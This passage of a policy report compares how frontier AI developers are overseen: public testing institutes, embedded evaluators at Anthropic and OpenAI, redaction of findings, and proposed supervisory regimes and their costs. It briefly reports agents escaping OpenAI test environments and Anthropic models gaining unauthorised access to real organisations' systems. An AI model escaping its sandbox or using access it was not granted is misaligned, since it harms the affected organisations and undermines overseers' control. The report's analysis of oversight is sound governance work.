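Job security has also traditionally attracted people to public service, and pay cannot easily replace it. The SEC lost about 18 percent of its employees in fiscal 2025, a larger share than in any year from 1994 to 2001, when its staff were still on the General Schedule. Eastern Research Group found that FDA staff highly valued remote work and flexible hours, and warned that the federal restrictions announced in January 2025 could lead more of them to leave.

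## How wide is the gap in frontier AI, and which remedies are already in use?

Governments began hiring specialists to examine the most capable AI models in 2023, decades after bank supervisors and drug regulators started hiring theirs. Frontier developers, the companies that build these models, pay researchers far more than governments do. They also hold most of the information an overseer would need, and few public bodies can make them share it.

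### Public bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests companies' models and does its own research on their risks. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and helps develop standards. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

| Body | Staff and money | Access to companies' models |
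|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | By agreement with the company |
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in fiscal 2024 | By agreement with the company |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them working on other parts of AI policy | By legal order if necessary |

The British institute's budget was about a fifteenth of what the OCC spent in fiscal 2025. But the OCC supervises hundreds of banks, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the institute had more money for each company. Pay is a harder constraint than total budget. In 2025 the institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 (a little under $200,000), close to the ordinary ceiling on US federal salaries. Anthropic, a leading developer, was then advertising many research jobs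 at more than $300,000, not counting shares.

CAISI had much less money, and its leadership has changed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would become its director. Neither CAISI nor the British institute has its own legal power to demand access to a model, so a company that dislikes their questions can stop cooperating.

The AI Office is in a stronger position. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer under Article 91 of the AI Act. Under Article 92, it can demand access to a model, including its source code, and run its own tests. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk. The Commission can also appoint panel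 members to test a model on its behalf, which would let it borrow skills its staff lack, much as the EMA does.

The office has had these powers for only four months. They apply to models on the EU market, but it is less certain how far they cover models that a company uses only internally. Companies now use their newest models to write code and do research before releasing them, so some of the most important evidence about risk comes from that period.

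### METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a remedy borrowed from banking. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, in a passage that Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

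Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on October 15. It gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, company hardware, a workspace and about the same internal access as its own risk-assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), describes the terms in detail. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend).

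Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture. It says that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other firms and could accidentally leak architectural details. It adds that these details seldom matter for judging risk, and it can make an exception when they do. METR must also keep the six people's work separate from its other staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

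According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company does not publish the information instead because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, so in this case the firm itself is trying to close the expertise gap.

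METR has more access than Anthropic's other evaluators. In the most limited arrangements, Anthropic chooses what the evaluator sees and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and has the final say on whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified and how much access it had.

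A team of six is small compared with the teams that the New York Fed and the OCC have kept at the largest banks. METR has only about 35 employees, according to Gyges, so it could not place many teams of six without hiring.

Access also takes up the company's time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological risks in its February risk report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, then asked more than 70 further questions over two months, 春夏冬 reports. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review.

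### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 that his company would also give evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a limited task.

Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. It has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

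Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI can give useful technical advice, but the public should not treat it as an independent overseer.

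The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI. Much of the detail on Transluce comes from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access to systems and staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team has; employees encouraged to talk freely | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, including at least one internal model; selected tests and many transcripts |
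| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations | Disclosure and cooling-off periods under OpenAI's protocols | OpenAI's protocols, and OpenAI approves each member of the team |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in agreed categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
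| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| How it ends | Anthropic takes part voluntarily and could stop | Expires unless both sides extend it | Expires, though both sides intend a broader assessment in early 2027 |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask to see more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. The committee has authority over the company but is part of OpenAI's own governance.

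The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Transluce may find a problem in a model that OpenAI's staff already use every day and be unable to tell the public. The finding may never come out if OpenAI doesn't release the model. If OpenAI does release it, the problem may already be public by then, or OpenAI may have fixed it.

### Talking to employees

OpenAI's rules on contact with employees have drawn the most criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx also said that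 none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Apollo Research also cannot publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report, Mowshowitz notes. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, but it also means an employee's warning may not reach the public unless the company agrees that it is true.

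An OpenAI employee worried about a model might keep quiet if the company will know that the conversation took place. Boeing's limits on contact between its ODA members and the FAA carried a similar risk. Anthropic's arrangement looks better on this point because it encourages employees to speak freely to people from METR.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he says it does not meet Altman's September promise. He accepts that it may satisfy a weaker commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

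### What changed in a year

The new terms are still a clear improvement on those OpenAI offered a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviewed and approved what assessors published, to protect confidential information and check the facts. Its sample contract made the results of tests on unreleased models confidential. The contract's terms were also confidential, so an assessor could not freely explain the conditions it had worked under.

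Apollo Research and Transluce can now describe those conditions, and Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions and the ban on internal-only models. OpenAI can still delay publication. One of the principles it published in September is that the company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense when a finding would show outsiders how to defeat a safeguard, but less sense for a finding about the company's conduct, which nobody could use in an attack.

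### METR's assessment of November 2026

On November 5, METR published the first substantial result from this kind of access, an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. AI that helps build better AI could leave less time to find and fix safety problems.

To estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. It conducted about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

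One basis for the estimate was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

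METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace had doubled, then without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Benchmark scores alone cannot show AI's share of the acceleration, so METR needed internal access to see how the company's researchers work.

### What the public version left out

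METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In its unpublished report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It wrote that this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up of more than two also seemed plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

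Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but only readers of the private report could have known how close the estimate was to two. The difference mattered because Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold to judge the risk from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

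An earlier review gives more evidence that access changes conclusions. In October METR staff read the private version of another part of the risk report, which described past cases of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. 春夏冬 reports that those cases led the staff to rate some risks higher than the public version suggested. The staff recommended that Anthropic publish four of the passages it had withheld.

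### Most of the best evidence redacted

Readers of the November assessment cannot check much of it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

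This reason is serious because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would hurt Anthropic's business and perhaps safety. But the assessment was about what speeds up research, so almost any good evidence on that question could also help a competitor. A redaction rule that removes little from a report on security incidents can remove most of the evidence from a report on this subject.

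METR did what it could to limit the damage from the redactions by disclosing that they had affected important evidence and listing which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. This disclosure was limited because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

The assessment only partly tests the terms that Anthropic announced in October. METR had started work in August, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than redacting a few agreed categories. METR's next report on a sensitive subject will be a fairer test if Anthropic keeps to the narrower right.

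The subject of a review also seems to predict how much is redacted better than the company's formal rights do. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review but removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review was fairly light and relied on a single document. Earlier in the year, METR assessed internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Evaluators with deeper access probably see more that a company does not want to publish, so redaction may become a bigger problem as access improves.

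Before the November assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra warned about relying on private evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant can keep a client's records private because other accountants would apply much the same rules to them. More experts need to see the evidence when they still disagree about how to interpret it.

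The November assessment supports Cotra's argument. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Outsiders have still drawn large conclusions from the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human help, possibly less than a year away. He added that the report had led many people to expect faster progress. Those people had to trust METR's reading of evidence they could not see.

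Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but they can still order a bank to fix a problem. METR influences companies mainly by publishing, so it loses some of its ability to put pressure on Anthropic when the company redacts the evidence for a finding.

### How independent is METR?

In a September article, Gyges argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away.

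METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Such closeness can lead to cultural capture, even without bad faith.

METR takes no money from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free use of their models, which can be worth a great deal. Gyges also notes that METR grew out of an organisation supported by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also funded a programme at the research institute RAND that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the funder intended this money for METR but concedes that he cannot prove it.

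His accusation that Amodei compared METR to a bank regulator in order to sabotage real regulation goes well beyond this evidence. METR later criticized Anthropic's public wording and said the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which counts against the idea that METR simply protects Anthropic. The finding that research had sped up is weaker evidence of independence, because Amodei had already made AI-driven research his leading concern in September and used it to argue for slowing down.

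METR could not follow everything Anthropic's thousands of employees do, so the objection about numbers is partly right. But overseers in other industries are outnumbered too, and according to the 1980 review of the FAA, a small group of strong specialists could still be effective. METR's larger difficulty is that its small pool of specialists now has to cover OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

Access also does not guarantee that evaluators use good methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that reviewers' skills must suit the system they assess and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She added that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

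Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. He exaggerates what bank examiners can do, since only a court can send a banker to prison. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic could end METR's access if it no longer wanted the scrutiny. The bad publicity if METR announced this might deter Anthropic, but only as long as the public continues to care.

### Who pays the evaluators

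The company did not pay METR for its work on the November assessment or Transluce for its pilot. This protects the evaluators' independence but leaves them dependent on donors, who may not be able to fund teams inside every frontier developer for years. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation and related safety work over five years, according to 春夏冬.

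Anthropic says the money should eventually come from the government or a fund with several contributors, but neither source exists yet. Banks also pay for their own supervision, but they cannot refuse to, whereas Accenture's client can take its business elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has given itself until December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

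## Which remedies could work for frontier AI, and under what conditions?

A government that wanted to support embedded evaluators, or replace them with its own staff, could copy the remedies that banking, aviation and drug regulators have used. Each remedy worked because of conditions in its industry, and frontier AI meets only some of those conditions.

Frontier AI best meets the conditions on funding and the number of firms. A handful of rich developers could pay for their own oversight, and there are enough of them for an overseer to compare one with another.

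Legal powers are more uneven. The EU can demand access to a model, and Article 93 of the AI Act lets it make a developer withdraw one from the European market. British and American testers need the companies' consent. In June 2026 the US government nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to take two models offline for a time, and OpenAI made major changes to one of its models at the government's request, according to 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*. Both companies thought the measures too severe for the risk. American officials can therefore halt a model, though they have no settled way of assessing it. METR's staff at Anthropic, who can make such assessments, have no power to halt a model.

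Other conditions are harder to meet. Overseers need outcomes that test their predictions, standards that last long enough to apply, experts who do not work for the firms, and products that change slowly enough to check. Frontier AI is weak on all four. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. A certificate is also of little use if the system changes after the test.

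| Remedy | Conditions that made it work | Does frontier AI meet them? | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing predictions with outcomes | Frequent outcomes, stable measures | Only for small failures | Partial |
| Special pay | A fee base and a legal power over pay | The money exists, but most overseers lack the power | Good, with a new law |
| Secondment | Many employers, and experts outside the regulated firms | Most experts work for a few direct rivals | Poor for judging, fair for advice |
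| Pooled national experts | A shared law and skilled staff in several countries | Only the EU has the law, and skilled staff are scarce | Fair in the EU, weak elsewhere |
| In-house laboratories | Product samples, equipment and steady funding | Public laboratories exist, but most depend on voluntary access | Good, with guaranteed access |
| Delegation | Stable standards, and an authority able to redo a sample | For some security and management checks | Limited for new dangers |
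| Resident examiners | Legal access, power to act, several firms to compare | Several firms, but few legal rights | Good, with a new law |
| Approval before release | Tests that predict harm, power to refuse, enough time | Few agreed tests and little time | Weak for now |

### Counting small failures

A bank can compare its value-at-risk estimates with about 250 daily trading results a year, but an overseer has no comparable data on catastrophic AI failures before one happens. Suppose a developer estimates its chance of causing a catastrophe at under 1 percent a year. To rule out a higher chance with 95 percent confidence, an overseer would need about 300 catastrophe-free years from one developer (0.99^300 is about 0.05), or 60 from each of five developers, and the models would have changed many times by then.

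Smaller failures do happen often enough to be counted. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from its test environments. Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*).

An overseer could ask each developer to predict how often small escapes will happen with a new model, and what share its monitoring will catch. A developer whose predictions are repeatedly too optimistic does not understand its systems as well as it thinks. But the number of escapes found also depends on how hard the company looks, as the number of defects found at Boeing did, and nobody knows how the rate of small escapes relates to the chance of a catastrophe.

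Bank supervisors use stress tests and extra capital for losses too rare to backtest. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes adapting both to risks that build up inside several developers at once. A simple buffer might require a developer to add safeguards well before a model's test score reaches the danger level. Like the factor of three in the 1996 bank rules, this would be crude, but the overseer would not need to know exactly how wrong the test is. Stress tests cover only the scenarios people think of. Carpenter and Ezell note in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the tests run before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

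### Hiring, borrowing and sharing experts

Special pay should be the easiest remedy to apply to frontier AI, because it depends on law and money and hardly at all on the technology. As in finance, it would fall well short of what the best-paid specialists earn in industry, where many also receive shares, which a government cannot match.

Secondment from developers would be riskier than secondment from accounting firms. A British regulator can keep a seconded accountant away from their own firm's clients and still assign them other cases. If five developers compete directly, a secondee from one of them gains from leniency toward that company and from harshness toward the other four, so they should withdraw from every case. Secondees would also see rivals' secrets. They could still help to design tests or train permanent staff. Universities, nonprofits and national laboratories are a better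 source of experts to judge a particular model, although they have fewer people with recent experience of building frontier models.

The European Medicines Agency can pool national experts because a shared law gives them the data and gives their joint opinion legal weight. The EU could do something similar with its panel of independent AI experts. Allied governments without a shared law could share test methods more easily than results, since a detailed finding about a model's ability to attack computer networks may itself be a security secret. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allied governments to hesitate to accept standards from an American body that industry pays for.

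### Which checks to keep in public hands

A public AI laboratory needs access to models and enough computing power to test them, just as FDA chemists need samples and instruments. Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff but no guaranteed access to developers' newest models. Its scientists can develop methods on models that anyone can download, as Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Public vs Private Bodies*, but they need the newest models to know whether those methods work on them.

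No government could do every check itself. Stein and colleagues examined nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and derived a rule for dividing the work:

1. Decide how critical the check is, based on the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verifying the firm's claims and the sensitivity of the information.
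2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access for it, or could build them efficiently.
3. Choose an auditor with the independence and resources that the check requires.

For frontier AI, they conclude that public bodies, or specialists those bodies appoint, should run the tests that need deep access to a model and concern critical dangers. Private auditors under public oversight could handle simple benchmarks and most checks of a company's management and security.

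Stein and colleagues rated each industry's conditions from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Accounting averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while their estimate for advanced AI ran from 1.7 to 2.86. An overseer could therefore place AI near financial securities, at 1.5, or above nuclear cybersecurity, depending on how dangerous it already believed AI to be.

Stein and colleagues also acknowledge that their study describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure how well it works. The study counts aviation as a regime with heavy public involvement, yet the FAA let Boeing handle safety documents for the 737 MAX's new flight-control software. However, the rule applies to each check separately, and by its criteria the FAA should have kept the checks on a new system that could move the flight controls. Applied to each check in this way, the rule is a sensible guide to delegation in AI.

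An authority that delegates must also be able to redo some of the work. Suppose a developer runs hundreds of safety tests and a public team repeats 30 of them, chosen at random. If 10 percent of the developer's results are wrong, the team has a 96 percent chance of selecting at least one wrong result (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2 percent are wrong, the chance is 45 percent. Such checks are more practical for AI than for aviation, because repeating a test on the same model costs much less than flying an aircraft again. But the team must be able to tell an error from ordinary variation in the model's answers, and it cannot find a danger that no test covers by repeating tests.

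### Permanent supervision

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has published Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which proposes supervision modelled mainly on banking. A law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. They would begin by spreading good practice and could later delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

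A longer paper behind the proposal, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, supervision could achieve it, and the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion.

The need for something like a permanent team at each developer is fairly clear, because detailed rules would soon go out of date and companies use new models internally before any release. The team could follow that internal use through regular data, meetings and occasional deep investigations, while a review tied to a release would start too late. The team would not always have to work in the developer's building, but working there when it needed access to a model's internals would reduce the risk of leaking the model.

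The OpenAI escapes illustrate both why supervision is needed and why it is difficult. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If OpenAI's own engineers took two months, outsiders who knew less about the system might have taken longer. The OCC's residents at JPMorgan also had the relevant reports and did not question them. The most doubtful part of the case for supervision is therefore whether it could work. Wills accepts that supervisors may become too deferential, especially when companies pay so much more, and that their access would make them a target for hackers.

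A supervisor can do useful work without understanding every system better than its engineers do. It can require an explanation of strange traffic by a fixed date. When one developer finds a problem, it can also order the others to search for it, as Anthropic did voluntarily after OpenAI's disclosure. Bank supervisors do much the same in horizontal reviews, and five developers are enough for such a review.

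Examiners of frontier AI developers would need to rotate more often than the OCC's bank examiners do. At the OCC's pace of one move every five years, an examiner would need more than 20 years to reach a fifth developer. Rotating examiners every two years, while keeping a few colleagues in place each time, would spread knowledge faster without emptying a team.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators need the secure pay and power to act that bank supervisors have, and a known path for escalating a concern from a question to an order. They propose a fund that all developers pay into, and contracts that would let an outsider stop very large training runs, the release of highly capable models, or the operation of agents outside a closed test environment. As a precedent, they cite the New York clearing house, which examined its member banks before the United States had a central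 bank and suspended or expelled those that failed.

Expulsion hurt a bank because it needed the clearing house to do business. A developer can sell its models without belonging to any such body, so a contract would bind it only for as long as it chose to stay in. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the arrangement would need a law to last. Legal powers also help only if the supervisor uses them. Their example is the Swiss supervisor FINMA, which had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but did not use its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

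### Approval before release

An FDA for AI would go further than supervision, because no model could go on sale until the regulator had approved it. Carpenter and Ezell define this approach as required testing combined with a veto. Companies test more carefully when their sales depend on the results, and they try to keep a good reputation with the regulator because they will need its approval again. The incentive to protect that reputation should be strong in AI, where developers release new models often.

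Other features of drug approval fit frontier AI badly. Every pill of an approved drug contains the same molecule, but a developer or customer can retrain a model or connect it to new software. The regulator would have to decide when the result counts as a new product. Drug trials measure familiar harms, such as liver damage, in large samples, but for many AI harms nobody can give a reliable probability, and some have never happened. A model can also do damage or be stolen before it reaches the regulator. A company might develop a model secretly or abroad, although the large data centres it needs would be hard to hide.

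Carpenter and Ezell call this a poor fit for now, but not impossible. The United States also gained its power to block new medicines gradually. A 1906 law let the government remove harmful drugs already on sale, and decades later, as testing methods improved, it gained the power to review drugs before sale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar progression for AI. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps need permission.

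If regulation develops step by step, the worst harm could occur before the regulator has learned enough to prevent it, as Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge. This is a good reason to give a supervisor, early on, the power to halt a model in an emergency, even if routine approval has to wait. Officials would need to explain each use of this power and allow a quick appeal, because they would often be acting on weak evidence.

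### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers, is funded by the industry and is supervised by the SEC. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The Trump administration was considering a similar plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft order has circulated internally but has not been issued (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

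A self-regulatory body for AI is attractive because it could pay well and hire quickly. The law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks or judging developers' safeguards (abstract in Legal Theory Blog: *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). In a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulation should have at most a narrow role alongside public oversight.

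Thirty days is very short. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and SecureBio's questions alone took two months. The FDA's experience suggests that reviewers rush difficult cases as a deadline approaches. A review could start during training, and the body could stop the clock while a developer answers questions, as the EMA does. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish how long a model took to build, how long outsiders took to check it, and a rule, set in advance, for what must be finished before the next step. A short check can be adequate, but a growing backlog of unanswered questions from one model to the next would be a warning sign.

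The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the most detailed objection to self-regulation, based on the history of securities regulation. A 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. SEC chairman William O. Douglas compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. Gaps in the exchanges' performance led Congress to expand the SEC's authority in 1975, and federal officials gradually took control of the rules and disciplinary decisions. Cato expects the same to happen in AI, partly because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand coercive power to a private body. A federal appeals court found in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could block a model would have comparable power, and the supervision needed to make that power lawful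 would remove much of the speed that made self-regulation attractive.

Cato would instead create several private bodies, each covering one kind of danger and overseen by an existing agency. The cybersecurity agency might oversee one and the health department another, while CAISI would set common thresholds. The government would either make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or block a model.

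Keeping punishment in public hands is sensible. But Congress had to strengthen the SEC because private regulators left gaps, so it could give an AI body's public supervisor real powers and expert staff from the start, a conclusion Cato does not draw. Splitting the work would also spread scarce AI specialists over several bodies, and no existing agency is the obvious one to handle the risk that a model escapes human control. Cato's best answer is that health and cybersecurity agencies already employ people who understand the harm a model might cause. But a single AI supervisor could borrow those people for particular reviews, much as the EMA borrows assessors.

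Any such body would have to stay independent of the companies that fund it. The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that developers pay for shared testing equipment, but that only non-industry money fund the work of defining what counts as safe. The SEC would be a strange choice of supervisor because it oversees securities, has been losing staff and made little use of its earlier powers over investment banks' risk models.

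### An illustration: a team for five developers

In the years after the financial crisis, the New York Fed had 15 to 40 examiners for each of the largest banks. At 40 examiners per developer, a public team supervising five frontier developers would need 200 people. Another 50 central specialists to compare the companies and run independent tests would bring the team to 250.

The table shows what this team would cost if everyone earned the maximum on the ordinary federal pay scale, or the $400,000 maximum available to some FDA scientists. Both estimates assume that benefits, offices and security cost half as much as salaries, and that computing costs $50 million a year.

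| Annual cost | Ordinary federal ceiling | Special scale |
|---|---|---|
| Salary per person | $197,200 | $400,000 |
| Salaries for 250 people | $49 million | $100 million |
| Benefits, offices and security | $25 million | $50 million |
| Computing | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total | $124 million | $200 million |
| Share of $25 billion in revenue | 0.50% | 0.80% |
| Share of $100 billion in revenue | 0.12% | 0.20% |

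The $25 billion is the figure Stein and colleagues used for the US generative AI industry in 2024, and the $100 billion is a round number for a larger industry. Even the more expensive team would cost about as much per year as Anthropic alone expects to invest in an average year under its plans with Accenture.

The team's size is less certain than its cost. Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists how many people a thorough audit of one model would need if the risks were high. They estimated that four kinds of in-depth test would each take 10 to 100 people for a month, and judging the results would take another 3 to 20, for a total of 43 to 420 person-months per model. If each of the five developers released four major models a year, the audits would occupy between 72 and 700 people full time. A team of 250 falls within that very wide range, although AI tools may since have reduced the work.

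Stein and colleagues also scaled other regulators' staff to the AI industry's revenue. The FAA has about 29 auditing staff per billion dollars of revenue, and at that ratio a $25 billion AI industry would need roughly 720 people. The FDA's ratio for medical devices gives about 160. If the industry grew to $100 billion, the FAA's ratio would require 2,900 people, even if developers released no more models than before. The number of developers and models is a better guide to the workload than revenue.

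Funding the team would be easier than keeping that funding secure. If the five developers split the cost of the more expensive version equally, each would pay $40 million a year, and losing one would cut the budget by a fifth. The OCC, by contrast, spreads its costs over hundreds of banks. A law could set the total and divide it among the remaining developers, as US law does with the FDA's programme fees, so that no company could weaken the team by leaving.

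Recruitment would be the hardest part. A team of 250 would be larger than METR and the AI Security Institute's 2025 technical staff combined, and hiring mainly from them would weaken the existing evaluators. The higher pay scale costs $76 million more a year, which is worth paying if it attracts people who would otherwise work for developers. New specialists also take time to learn the job, as they do at the FDA, so a government that waited for a crisis before hiring would have few useful examiners when it needed them.
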